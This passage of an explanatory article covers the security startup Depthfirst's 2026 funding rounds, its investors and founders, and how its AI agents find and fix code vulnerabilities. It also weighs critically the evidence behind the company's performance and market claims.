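# Depthfirst's $40 million Series A and its AI agents for code security

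## What is a software vulnerability, and what is a Series A?

Depthfirst is a San Francisco company whose AI agents look for security flaws in software and propose fixes. On 14 January 2026 it announced that it had raised $40 million in a Series A, which is a young company's first large sale of shares to venture investors. The venture capital firm Accel led the round. Eleven weeks later, Depthfirst announced an $80 million Series B.

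A software vulnerability, or flaw for short, is a weakness that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of such flaws, defines it more broadly in *Vulnerability* as conditions or behaviors that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". For example, software that lets strangers read your medical file violates an implicit policy even if nobody wrote that rule down. Most bugs, such as a misplaced button, are not vulnerabilities because an attacker can't use them. Some vulnerabilities come from a careless setting, or from two sound programs that interact in a way neither programmer expected, and these are hardly bugs at all.

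Suppose a clinic shows patients their test results on a website. Each result has a number, which the browser sends to the clinic's server when a patient opens that result. The server checks that the patient has logged in, finds the result and sends it back. But the programmer forgot to make the server check whether the result belongs to that patient, so any patient can get somebody else's results by sending a different number.

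This is one of the most common flaws on the web. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and Australia's cyber security center, reports that in 2019 flaws of this kind exposed more than 800 million personal financial files at a single US company, including bank statements and mortgage documents. According to the advisory, the problem persists because every application has its own rules about who may see what, so programmers cannot use a ready-made check. Some other vulnerabilities let an attacker take over a computer, and a few, in software that runs machinery, can injure people.

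### From discovery to an installed fix

Suppose the clinic bought its software from a supplier that sells to hundreds of clinics. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the handling of a flaw into six phases. First, a researcher discovers the missing check. The researcher then reports it to the supplier, or to a go-between such as CERT/CC if the supplier does not answer. The supplier's staff confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. They write and test a patch, a small change to the program that removes the flaw. The supplier and the researcher then tell the public about the flaw. Last, each clinic installs the patch, and its patients remain exposed until it does.

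In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the supplier privately, and both keep it secret until a fix is ready. Publishing a flaw before a patch exists tells attackers about a weakness that users cannot yet repair. But in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), CISA and four partner organizations warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the same flaw on their own, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. They advise suppliers to answer a researcher within a set time, such as two or three business days, and to let the researcher check the fix. They also advise against "silent fixes", where a supplier repairs a flaw without mentioning it. Users are less likely to install an update if they do not know it closes a security hole. CISA and its partners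 acknowledge that expectations differ for the maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse), many of whom are volunteers.

A flaw that becomes public usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The CVE Program keeps one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, and authorizes organizations around the world, many of them software suppliers, to assign the numbers. CVE-2022-0732, for instance, is a missing check like the clinic's. CISA connects it to the leak of text messages, call records, photos and locations from hundreds of thousands of phones on which somebody had installed spying apps.

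The number identifies a flaw but doesn't show how severe it is. Analysts rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. In the bands that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes for recent versions of the system, a score from 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or more critical. The basic score describes the flaw, not where the program runs. A critical flaw in a program that almost nobody uses may matter less than a medium one in a program that every bank runs, so suppliers and users need more than this score to decide what to fix first.

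Code that a company writes for itself and never releases mostly falls outside this system. If a security tool finds a flaw in a customer's private code, the customer normally fixes it without announcing it, so no CVE record appears. Outsiders can look up what a security company has found in public software, but they have to rely on what the company and its customers choose to disclose about flaws in private code.

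### How people found flaws before AI agents

The oldest way to find flaws is to have someone read the code. A good reviewer knows what the software is for and can question what its programmer took for granted, so a reviewer who reads the right page of the clinic's code has a fair chance of noticing the missing check. But reviewers may not reach that page, because large programs run to millions of lines and change every day, skilled reviewers are few and expensive, and people get tired. Reviewers also tend to miss flaws that involve more than one file, where code in one file assumes something that another file, written years earlier by someone else, does not guarantee.

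A static analysis tool is a program that examines source code, the text that programmers write, without running it. Traditionally, these tools apply fixed rules. One common rule flags places where text typed by a user ends up inside a database command without first passing through a function that makes it safe. Such a tool can check an entire codebase after every change, and it gives the same results for the same code.

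However, it finds only what its rules describe, and an ordinary rule can't catch the clinic's flaw. Every line in that program is fine, but one is missing, and whether it's needed depends on how clinics work rather than on the code. A team can write a special rule for its own application, such as requiring every function that returns a patient's record to call the ownership check first. This works well if somebody thinks of the rule in time.

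Static analysis tools also have a reputation for false alarms. A tool may flag a dangerous path through the code that no user could take, because a condition three functions earlier rules it out. Better engineering helps only up to a point. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no program can correctly answer every question of this sort about every other program. Designers therefore have to choose between missing real flaws and reporting nonexistent ones, and most accept some of each.

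Fuzzing tests a running program by repeatedly feeding it malformed input, such as a damaged image file or a name ten thousand characters long, and watching for a crash. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reached and build new inputs from the ones that got furthest. A crash is strong evidence of a bug because the developer gets the exact input that caused it and can reproduce it. But a fuzzer can't find bugs in code that its inputs never reach, and on its own it detects only obvious failures such as crashes. It would miss the flaw in the clinic's website, which shows one patient another's results without crashing.

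Security teams can also use scanners that probe a live website, or pay experts to attack a system with its owner's permission. CISA recommends both for flaws like the clinic's, but cautions that not all scanners can detect this kind of flaw, that those that can may need special configuration and custom rules, and that some organizations lack the means for expert testing.

### What an agent and its harness add

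The AI models that now do this work are large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They take in text, including program code, and produce text. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a search function or a running copy of the program under test. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It supplies the instructions and relevant files, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and checks the final output.

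An agent given the clinic's code might compare the function that returns test results with the one next to it, which returns appointments. The appointments function checks whose appointment it is, but the test results function has no such check, so the agent can infer that somebody forgot it. It can then start a private copy of the website with two invented patients and test whether one can open the other's results. If the website blocks the attempt, the agent drops the suspicion.

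An agent can apply some of a human reviewer's sense of what code is for, and it can back up a guess with a test, as a fuzzer does. Depthfirst uses this contrast with older tools to sell its product. SiliconANGLE, in *Depthfirst secures $40M to expand agentic approach to software security* (2026), described the company's approach as looking beyond known patterns to how a system's parts are structured and work together.

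An AI agent can misread code and write a fluent, detailed but entirely mistaken account of a flaw, which takes longer to dismiss than a one-line warning from a static analysis tool. It may also report different flaws each time it runs on the same code. Each step costs money, so how thoroughly an agent searches depends partly on the budget.

Results also depend a good deal on the harness. If the harness shows the model one file at a time, the model may report a check as missing when it is in another file. The same model may get the answer right if it has the whole codebase and a working copy to test on. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a company can improve its results considerably without changing the model.

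### Recall and precision

Comparing these methods requires two numbers, recall and precision. Suppose a body of code contains 20 real flaws, and a tool makes 50 reports, of which 10 point to real flaws, each a different one. Those 10 reports are true positives, and the other 40 are false positives. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the tool finds, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. Precision is the share of the tool's reports that are real, here 10 out of 50, or 20%.

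Precision or recall is easy to raise if the other does not matter. A tool that flags every line of a program has perfect recall but is useless. If the program has 20 vulnerabilities, a tool that makes only one report, and is correct, has 100% precision but 5% recall.

Low precision wastes engineers' time. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each report, the 50 reports take 25 hours, 20 of them spent on flaws that don't exist. After a few weeks, people stop reading the reports, including those that describe real flaws. Low recall is harder to notice because the ten flaws the tool missed don't appear in any report. Suppose the tool's makers reduce its false positives from 40 to 10 and change nothing else. Precision rises from 20% to 50%, but recall stays the same because the tool still misses the same ten flaws.

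Precision is also easier to measure than recall. A customer can estimate precision by checking a sample of the reports, but calculating recall requires knowing how many flaws the software contains, and for real software nobody does. Testers instead use old versions of programs whose flaws have since become public, plant flaws on purpose, or count only the flaws that at least one of several tools found. These methods give different numbers, so a claim about recall is only as reliable as the list of flaws used to calculate it.

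### The terms of a funding round

Young companies tend to raise money in rounds, selling new shares each time, normally starting with a small seed round followed by lettered rounds. According to a glossary from the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, a Series A often supports a company that has its first customers and some proof that its idea works, and a Series B one that is expanding. The lead investor typically puts in the most money and proposes terms that the other investors tend to accept, as The Open University notes in *The Role of the Lead Investor*. A long list of investors in a funding announcement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since many may have relied on the lead investor's decision. Angel investors are individuals, usually wealthy, who invest their own money, while venture capital firms mostly invest other people's.

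A valuation is what a company and its investors agree the whole company is worth, and it determines how large a share the new money buys. It can refer to the company's worth before or after the investment. In the SEC's example, $250,000 buys 20% of a company valued at $1 million before the investment, but 25% if the $1 million includes the new money.

A company "in stealth" avoids publicity while it builds its product, though it may already be selling it. Depthfirst says it came out of stealth when it announced its Series A, but it had made its products generally available in late 2025 and already had paying customers.

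## Who invested in Depthfirst, and what is the money for?

Accel, a Silicon Valley firm best known for its early investment in Facebook, led the Series A. Five smaller firms also invested: Alt Capital, BoxGroup, Liquid 2 Ventures, Mantis VC and SV Angel. They mostly back young companies. The former American football quarterback Joe Montana co-founded Liquid 2, and the pop duo the Chainsmokers founded Mantis.

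Depthfirst also named five angel investors in its announcement: Jeff Dean, Kirsten Green, Colin Evans, Logan Kilpatrick and Julian Schrittwieser. The company did not disclose how much any firm or angel invested, and an angel's investment could be $25,000 or several million.

### The angel investors

Dean is the best known of the five. He co-founded Google Brain, one of the research groups behind modern AI, and was Google's chief scientist when Depthfirst announced the round. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left in August 2026 to start a company called Discovery Loop with three colleagues. Dean invested in Depthfirst personally, and Depthfirst did not name Google as an investor.

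Dean's investment in Depthfirst was also one of many. Goldman (2025), in *Jeff Dean, Google’s chief scientist, is quietly betting on the next wave*, counted 37 AI startups that Dean had backed in two years, most of them at an early stage. A few, such as the search company Perplexity, competed with Google. An investor who worked on several of the same deals told Goldman that Dean's name helps a startup because it shows that somebody in advanced technology "has looked at this and decided it's interesting". That is a fair description of what his backing shows. Dean knows a great deal about training AI models, but an investor with dozens of small investments expects many of them to fail, and nothing public suggests that he tested Depthfirst's product.

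Green founded Forerunner Ventures, which had earlier backed Faire, the previous company of one of Depthfirst's founders. Forerunner joined Depthfirst's next round, so Green is the only angel on the list whose interest visibly grew.

Evans is harder to identify. Signal's *Investing Profile*, an entry in a database of investors, lists a Colin Evans as a member of OpenAI's startup and venture partnerships team and the head of a small investment firm, Sandwith Ventures. Another version of the entry links the same person to Depthfirst's Series A. This is probably the right Evans, but the details may be wrong, because the database repeats jobs under the wrong employers and marks all of them as current.

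Kilpatrick ran developer relations at OpenAI before moving to Google, where he worked on AI Studio, a website for programmers who build on Google's models. Schrittwieser, a researcher, worked at DeepMind on AlphaGo and MuZero, programs that learned to play board games better than any person, and later joined Anthropic.

If Signal is right about Evans, four of the five angels have worked for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. That experience qualifies them to judge whether Depthfirst's founders understand AI, but it is less clearly relevant to whether a bank's security team would buy the product, which is closer to what Accel had to decide.

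### The founders

Qasim Mithani, Daniele Perito and Andrea Michi founded Depthfirst in 2024. Accel (2026) gave the fullest account of their earlier work when it announced its investment.

Mithani, the chief executive, was head of infrastructure at Databricks, which sells software for storing and analyzing large amounts of data, and before that held senior engineering jobs at Amazon's cloud business. Perito, the executive chair, did postdoctoral research in computer security at the University of California, Berkeley. He then joined the founding team of Cash App, a service for sending money by phone, and later co-founded Faire, an online wholesale market for shops. Michi, the chief technology officer, led research engineers at Google DeepMind and worked on reinforcement learning for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training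 strengthens the behaviors that score well.

One founder has run large computer systems, one has trained frontier models, and one has a research background in security and experience building a big company. When a company has sold its product for only three or four months, it has little sales history, so investors have little to judge it by except what the founders did before.

Depthfirst's list of its early employees has a similar balance. Three of the six came from Databricks, presumably because Mithani knew them. Only one, Mav Levin, has a title that includes "security". Levin previously worked at Anthropic and served in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, whose veterans have started many security companies. The list covers only the founding team, and the present staff may look quite different after two rounds of hiring.

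### What the first $40 million was for

Depthfirst said the Series A would pay for research and development, sales and marketing, and new staff in applied research, engineering, product and sales. Arghire's *Depthfirst Raises $40 Million for Vulnerability Management* and Fenwick, the law firm that represented the company in the deal, reported the same uses without adding a breakdown. The list would fit almost any software startup and doesn't show how much Depthfirst planned to spend on computing power, which can cost an AI company more than its staff.

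Accel said Depthfirst had signed at least one new business customer a week since launching its product about three months earlier. That would be roughly a dozen customers, but the value of their contracts is unclear. Twelve customers would bring in $240,000 a year if each paid $20,000, or $2.4 million if each paid $200,000.

Depthfirst named several of these customers, including Lovable, whose AI builds websites and apps from a written description, and Supabase, which runs databases for app developers. Accel led funding rounds for both in 2025. Venture capital firms routinely make introductions between companies they have invested in. These introductions can produce good customers, but a sale to a company with the same investor is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unconnected company. AngelList, a platform for startup investing, and Moveworks, which makes AI assistants for office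 workers, were also early customers.

### The Series B, 76 days later

On 31 March 2026, 76 days after announcing its Series A, Depthfirst announced an $80 million Series B. Meritech Capital, which usually invests at a later stage than Accel, led the round. Forerunner Ventures and The House Fund, which has close ties to Berkeley, invested for the first time. Accel, BoxGroup, Liquid 2, Alt Capital and Mantis invested again. SV Angel is not listed as a Series B investor, but firms that specialize in very young companies often skip later rounds.

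| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 January 2026 | 31 March 2026 |
| Amount | $40 million | $80 million |
| Lead investor | Accel | Meritech Capital |
| Other firms | Alt Capital, BoxGroup, Liquid 2 Ventures, Mantis VC, SV Angel | Forerunner Ventures, The House Fund, Accel, BoxGroup, Liquid 2 Ventures, Alt Capital, Mantis VC |
| Stated uses | Research and development, sales and marketing, hiring | Training more security models, a larger AI research team, sales to large companies |

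Companies more often leave a year or two between these rounds. Depthfirst announced its Series A in mid-January, though SecurityWeek's *Depthfirst Raises $80 Million in Series B Funding* described the round as closing then. Startups often wait weeks or months to announce a round, so the real gap between the two deals may have been longer. Even so, the company is unlikely to have spent much of the first $40 million by March. It more likely raised again because investors wanted to buy and the founders saw a good moment to sell.

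Depthfirst's stated plans for the money had become more specific. It planned to train more security models for new areas, enlarge its AI research team and sell to more large companies. It introduced the first of its own models the same day. In SiliconANGLE's *Depthfirst raises $80M to expand AI-native security platform and train domain-specific models* (2026), Michi argued that a company that controls the training can "optimize for what actually matters in your domain". Training models is expensive, so this plan explains a second, larger round better than sales and marketing would.

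Meritech's partner on the deal was Arsham Memarzadeh, who had joined the firm in 2025. According to Meritech Capital's *Arsham Memarzadeh*, he had previously handled investments in the security companies Wiz and Chainguard for another firm, Lightspeed. Google agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz for $32 billion. He had also handled Lightspeed's investment in ClickUp, a project management software company that Depthfirst named as a customer in its Series B announcement. As with Accel and Lovable, the connection may be innocent, but it makes the customer list less independent of the investor list than it first appears.

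The two rounds add up to exactly the $120 million Depthfirst says it has raised in total. This leaves no room for a seed round, although the company spent more than a year hiring engineers and building a product before January 2026. Perhaps the founders paid for that period themselves. The Series A figure may also include earlier funding, as is common for startups, in which case the new money in January was less than $40 million.

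### No published valuation or revenue

Neither announcement gives Depthfirst's valuation, revenue or number of customers. Private companies in the United States don't have to publish these figures, but startups valued at $1 billion or more usually advertise it. Two other security companies, Aikido and Torq, announced such valuations around the time of Depthfirst's Series A. Depthfirst's silence is weak evidence that its valuation was below $1 billion.

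The size of the Series B gives only a rough idea of Depthfirst's valuation. If investors bought 20% of the company for $80 million, it was worth $400 million after the deal. If they bought 10%, it was worth $800 million. Either share would be normal for a Series B, and nobody outside the deal knows which is closer to the actual figure.

Depthfirst does not appear to have announced another funding round or a sale of the company between June and early December 2026. *How Much Did DepthFirst Raise?*, an undated page from the business data seller ZoomInfo, lists only the Series A and Series B.

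### The investors' case

Mithani summed up the case for the company in January by saying that software is now "written faster than it can be secured". AI tools let programmers produce far more code, which brings new flaws, and attackers use AI to look for them. A security team with the same staff and tools falls further behind each month, so it will pay for AI agents that can keep up.

This argument can hold even if AI makes fewer mistakes per line than people do. Suppose a company's programmers write 100,000 lines of code a year with one flaw in every 10,000 lines, and its security team can find and fix ten flaws a year, just enough to keep up. Then the programmers start using AI and write 400,000 lines a year. Even if the AI makes half as many mistakes per line, the company gets 20 new flaws a year, and ten of them stay in the software. The team would have to fix twice as many flaws to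 keep up again.

Sara Ittelson, the Accel partner on the deal, said Depthfirst could transform a $400 billion market. She didn't explain the number, and it seems much too high for code security. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that the world would spend about $240 billion on all information security in 2026, and finding flaws in code accounts for only a small part of that.

There is better evidence that demand is growing. Muppidi reported in *Cybersecurity Startups’ Revenue Surges on AI Threats* that some security startups, including Chainguard, were growing faster because of AI-assisted attacks and the risks companies take on when they adopt AI. These startups sell different products from Depthfirst's, though, so their growth shows that customers are worried but not that they want what Depthfirst sells.

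By March, Mithani was also citing recent stock market moves as a sign that investors expected AI to disrupt established security companies. He argued that the winners would be companies with their own specialized models. Such disruption would hurt makers of older tools, but it would help Depthfirst only if he is also right about specialized models, since customers could instead turn to the general-purpose models of the large AI laboratories.

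### How often does AI-written code contain flaws?

Researchers have tested the claim that AI-written code brings new flaws, and they found many. In *BaxBench* (2025), Mark Vero, Niels Mündler, Victor Chibotaru and colleagues asked AI models to write the server side of small web applications, such as a login system or a shopping cart. They combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to get 392 tasks. They tested whether each program worked, then attacked it with exploits that security experts had prepared.

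The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote a working program for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into about half of each model's working programs. The true share of programs with flaws was probably higher, because the prepared attacks could have missed some weaknesses.

These were small programs written from scratch, whereas most professional programmers add features to existing software. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Songwen Zhao, Danqing Wang, Kexun Zhang and colleagues collected 200 feature requests from real open-source projects and gave them to AI agents along with the project's code. With Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet as the model, one agent produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. About five out of six working features therefore had a security flaw. Adding hints about the likely flaw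 to the request did not solve the problem.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately chose features that human programmers had got wrong the first time, which is how they knew what flaw to test for. The original programmers would have scored close to zero. The study shows that an agent makes many of the same mistakes as a person, but it can't show which of them makes those mistakes more often, and it provides little evidence about how many flaws there are in ordinary code.

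In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 470 sets of proposed changes to open-source programs, 320 written with AI and 150 apparently by people alone. Its tool reported about 1.6 times as many security problems per set of changes in the AI group. But the tool can raise false alarms, and CodeRabbit benefits if customers think AI-written code needs checking. The programmers who used AI may also have been less experienced or have done different work. A difference of this size could easily shrink or disappear in a fairer comparison.

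Flaws also turn up in AI-written software that people use, and one case involved two future Depthfirst customers, Lovable and Supabase. In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, and a colleague checked 1,645 applications built with Lovable. In 170 of them, about 10%, strangers could access data that should have been private because the application's database lacked proper rules about who could read what. Many of these databases ran on Supabase. The clinic's software was missing the same kind of check. The owners of the Lovable applications often could not read the code, so they had little chance of noticing the flaw. It was recorded as CVE-2025-48757, but Lovable disputed the record, arguing that customers are responsible for protecting their own application's data.

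All of this evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier. The models of late 2026 are much better programmers and may well write safer code, so the exact percentages are out of date. The investors' argument about volume is more durable, because more code still means more flaws unless the rate of flaws falls as fast as the amount of code rises. None of these studies measured how fast companies can secure the code they write, which is the other half of Mithani's claim. The improvements in AI that produce more code also make it cheaper to check, and if a coding agent could reliably review its own work, customers would have less reason to buy a separate product.

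## What does Depthfirst's product do?

Depthfirst calls its platform General Security Intelligence. It connects to a company's code repositories, looks for flaws and proposes fixes. It also searches for exposed passwords and checks third-party code. In June 2026 Depthfirst added Dependency Firewall, which blocks malicious packages before anyone installs them.

Almost everything public about the platform comes from Depthfirst. Its product pages describe what each function is supposed to do, and it has published longer accounts of how three customers use it: Moveworks, AngelList and Persona, which checks people's identities online for other businesses. Those accounts are also marketing, but they are better evidence than a product page because the customers' security staff put their names to them.

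### A missing check that looks correct

Suppose the clinic's supplier has fixed the flaw that let patients see each other's test results. A programmer then adds a button that lets clinic staff download a patient's results as a file. The new code checks that the user has logged in and works at the clinic, then finds the results and creates the file. Every line does what the programmer intended, but the code doesn't check whether the employee may read medical information. Receptionists work at the clinic too, and they may see appointments but not test results.

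Nobody could spot that mistake from the new code alone, since another clinic might let all its staff read everything, but somebody who knows this clinic would see it quickly. An AI agent could pick up the same knowledge from another part of the program, such as an older page that shows test results on screen and keeps receptionists out, or from a sentence the supplier has written about who uses the software. Depthfirst calls this kind of knowledge "context", and its platform has to collect it before it can find a flaw like this.

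### Connecting the code and mapping it

The supplier starts by giving Depthfirst's app access to its code repository, which stores every version of every file on a website such as GitHub or GitLab. Depthfirst says Moveworks did this in about ten minutes and also connected its artifact repository, which holds software that is ready to run. AngelList connected one repository for a two-week trial and added more later. Many programming tools connect to GitHub in the same way, so there is little reason to doubt this step.

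Depthfirst says several large language models then work in parallel for hours on each repository to produce a "component graph". The graph maps the program's parts, the outside code it uses and the routes data takes between them. In the clinic's software, it might show that the download button and the older results page read from the same database, even though their code is in different files.

Customers can add their own description of what a program does, who uses it and what information it handles. They can also write rules in plain English, such as "Only doctors and nurses may read test results."

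The company doesn't explain on its product pages how the models build the map or give figures for how often it is wrong. Mistakes in the map would carry over into every later step. The customer also has to supply some of the context. If nobody has written down that receptionists aren't allowed to read test results, and no other code implies it, the platform can't infer this rule.

### Reporting suspected flaws

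A deep scan covers the whole codebase, and AngelList runs one every week. A shorter scan examines each pull request, a proposed change that other programmers review before it becomes part of the program. Depthfirst's product page *Code* lists the shorter scan's time as two to five minutes. That is far too short to map a repository from scratch, so the scan presumably relies on the existing map. The programmer who wrote the download button would see a comment on the pull request before any receptionist could use the button.

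Hassan Ali, who runs application security at Moveworks, said the platform detects missing authorization checks that rule-based tools don't pick up. A Moveworks developer was surprised that the platform had compared the written description of a change with the code itself. These comments suggest that the platform uses context, but vendors choose which quotes to publish, and the comments can't show how often the platform misses something.

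AngelList had already tried to find such flaws with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, alongside a rule-based tool, but repeated AI scans of the same code gave different results. Depthfirst reports that its own platform, which also runs on language models, gave consistent results from one run to the next, but it doesn't explain how.

### Ranking the flaws

For each suspected flaw, the platform works out the conditions an attacker would need to exploit it, then checks whether they hold. AngelList's engineers can see this reasoning, which includes the full attack path for a serious flaw and an explanation of why an attacker couldn't exploit a minor one. The platform also looks for minor weaknesses that become serious in combination, which a tool that scored each weakness separately would rank low.

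During its trial, Moveworks also received a list of the alerts the platform had dismissed, with a reason for each. Any tool that hides false alarms can also hide real flaws, and the list lets the customer check for such mistakes.

Depthfirst says that if the conditions for an attack seem to hold, its agents try the attack on the running application. In the clinic's case, an agent would log in as a receptionist and try to download a test result. A successful download would be strong evidence that the flaw is real, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the software is safe, because the agent may have attempted it the wrong way.

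Depthfirst says that only findings "that can actually be triggered" reach the customer's list. A platform that followed this rule strictly would discard every real flaw its agents failed to exploit, which would raise precision but lower recall. AngelList's engineers did see minor findings marked as not exploitable, so Depthfirst may apply the rule less strictly than it says, or its practice may have changed since.

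The test also needs a running application and accounts to log in with, and a code repository doesn't normally include either. So Moveworks's ten-minute setup probably covered only scanning code and finished software.

### Proposing and checking a fix

The platform writes a pull request that fixes the flaw and matches the style of the customer's existing code. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that the agents "sometimes" produced fixes that were ready to merge. By July, Depthfirst was promising a pull request for every confirmed flaw. Moveworks's developers apply some fixes with one click, so the feature clearly exists, but how often the fixes are good is harder to know.

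Depthfirst advertises this as fixing flaws "autonomously", although a developer still reviews each change and decides whether to merge it. Developers can comment on a bad suggestion in GitHub. The company says the platform learns from these comments and shows customers what it has learned.

After a developer merges the fix, the agents repeat the original attack, and the platform marks the flaw as resolved only if the attack fails. This is a sensible precaution, since a change to the code doesn't always remove the problem. But a fix that passes this test could block the receptionists' download button and still leave them another way to reach the same results. It could also lock out the nurses, who need those results. A developer therefore still has to read the fix. Depthfirst describes the repeated attack on its product pages, but not in its accounts of Moveworks and AngelList.

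### Exposed passwords and keys

Programs use passwords and digital keys to log in to other services, and programmers sometimes leave these "secrets" in the code, where anyone who can read the repository can copy them. Deleting the file doesn't help much, because the repository keeps the old version. Depthfirst's *Product Release* describes a scanner that searches the full history, including deleted files, for secrets.

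Many scanners look for known formats, which works well for keys that always start with the same few letters, but not for passwords that look like any other string of characters. Depthfirst's example is a username and password for Maven Central, a public library of Java code. Neither had a distinctive format, but the type of file and the names next to them showed what they were for. Anyone who copied them could have published a malicious version of someone else's software.

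The scanner then tries each secret on the service it belongs to, and customers can see the exact command it used. This saves a lot of work, because many of the secrets in old code have expired. The testing also gives Depthfirst a list of working passwords, which would be very valuable to a thief. The company says it encrypts the list and controls who can open it. It also reports that its scanner beat competitors on 600 secrets from public GitHub repositories, but the dataset is internal, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

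Depthfirst has since extended this function to personal information in code and data files. It also looks for hidden backdoors, places in a program where a particular input gives someone special access.

### Third-party components

Most programs contain a lot of code that their programmers didn't write. They use packages, ready-made pieces of software for common jobs such as reading image files, and those packages often use other packages. A tool that warns about every package with a known flaw can easily produce hundreds of warnings for a large program, many of them about code that the program never runs.

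Depthfirst ranks these flaws by whether the customer's program can reach them. Suppose the clinic's software uses an image package with a flaw in how it reads one obscure format. If the software never opens files in that format, fixing the flaw can wait. The flaw may become reachable when a programmer adds a feature that opens such files, so the platform also checks changes to a program's packages before developers merge them.

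Moveworks used the platform's record of its installed packages in November 2025, after attackers compromised hundreds of packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The malicious code, known as Shai-Hulud 2.0, spread by itself and stole passwords. According to Depthfirst, the platform helped Moveworks confirm quickly that it wasn't affected. This required only a record of which packages Moveworks had installed, so the platform didn't have to discover the attack itself.

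### Dependency Firewall

Dependency Firewall, which Depthfirst launched on 1 June 2026, deals with deliberately malicious software packages. Attackers often give these packages names similar to those of popular ones. A package can run a script as soon as it is installed, so it may do harm before anyone has looked at the code. AI has made this problem bigger because coding agents install packages on their own, and office workers who use AI to build small programs install them too.

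The firewall sits between a company's computers and the public registries. According to Depthfirst's *Introducing Dependency Firewall*, the system analyzes each new version of a package when its author publishes it, rather than when a customer requests it. It examines the code and the installation script, runs the package to see what it does, and looks for anything unusual about the publisher. It also checks the package's dependencies and consults lists of known threats. When someone at the company tries to install the package, the firewall allows it, holds it for review or blocks it.

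Customers can add their own rules, such as refusing any package less than a certain number of days old. This rule is useful even if the analysis is good, because running and examining a package takes time, and Depthfirst doesn't explain what happens if someone requests a package seconds after it appears. Waiting a few days also gives other researchers more time to catch a malicious package.

No security product can guarantee that "nothing dangerous makes it through", as Depthfirst's press release promised. The announcement gives no figures for how many malicious packages the firewall misses or how many good ones it blocks. Customers can override its decisions, which implies that the company expects some to be wrong. The company also cited Verizon's finding that 48% of the data breaches Verizon analyzed involved ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files for money. But ransomware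 gets into companies in many other ways, so this figure doesn't measure the danger from packages.

### Agentic Pentesting

A penetration test, or pentest, is an attack on a system with its owner's permission. In March 2026 Depthfirst's product list included Dynamic Testing, which looked for flaws in running applications. By July the list had Agentic Pentesting instead. The change may be partly a new name, but Depthfirst now sells Agentic Pentesting as a way to find new flaws as well as to confirm possible flaws that the code scanner flags.

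Depthfirst's *Agentic Pentesting* describes agents that log in, move around an application and try several steps in sequence. They can work with all of the customer's code, some of it or just a web address. They can also use accounts with different levels of access, as testing the clinic's download button would require. The agents also check AI features for prompt injection, in which text in a document causes an AI model to follow an attacker's instructions. Depthfirst recommends the product for live systems, but *Agentic Pentesting* doesn't explain how the agents avoid damaging a customer's data.

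### Which customers are public?

Depthfirst named Lovable, Supabase, Moveworks and AngelList as customers when it announced its Series A, and it had added ClickUp and Persona by March 2026. Clauday's *depthfirst Raises $80M Series B to Secure the Code Agents Write*, an article on a news aggregator, also lists incident.io, which makes software for handling outages. In its Dependency Firewall announcement, Depthfirst quotes the security chief of an unnamed Fortune 100 company, which is presumably also a customer.

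All seven named companies are technology businesses whose own programmers can judge a proposed fix and merge it. A hospital or factory that buys most of its software would have much less use for the platform because it can't change that code. Its software suppliers would be more natural customers.

### What Depthfirst has not disclosed

Depthfirst's product pages mention "multiple LLMs" but don't name them, so customers can't tell from them how much of the work Depthfirst's own model does or whether another AI company's models also process their code. The choice of models affects the quality of the results and how many companies a customer has to trust.

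Depthfirst has no public price list. Depthfirst (2026) ties its customer terms to individual order forms, which suggests that it negotiates prices with each customer. It advertised a free two-week trial in March 2026. Without prices, outsiders can't tell whether the platform costs less than the engineers' time it is supposed to save.

It is also unclear how Depthfirst handles customers' code. Depthfirst's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers contact details and website visits but doesn't mention source code, perhaps because it predates the product launch by months. The product pages don't specify how long the company keeps a customer's code or whether it trains models on it. They also don't make clear whether what the platform learns from one customer's feedback affects another's results. Customers may well get answers in their contracts, and a company like AngelList, which handles sensitive financial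 data, would be unlikely to sign without them.

CybersecTools' *depthfirst Platform*, an entry in a product directory, lists the platform as SOC 2 Type II certified. For this certification, an outside auditor checks over several months whether a company's security controls work. Large companies often require it of their software vendors, and it offers some reassurance that Depthfirst protects the data it holds, but customers can't learn from it which other companies receive their code.

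## What do the performance figures in the funding announcements show?

In its January 2026 announcement, Depthfirst said its agents found eight times as many true positives as "traditional static analysis tools" and cut false positives by 85%. It also claimed a 90% improvement on CyberGym, a public test of whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws. Depthfirst explained the CyberGym figure in a separate article, but it doesn't appear to have published a method for the other two figures.

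### Eight times the true positives, 85% fewer false positives

Depthfirst did not name the tools it compared itself with, the code it scanned or the people who decided which reports were real. Accel repeated both figures without adding these details. Arghire reported the first claim as finding eight times more flaws than "traditional security solutions", a much wider group than static analysis tools.

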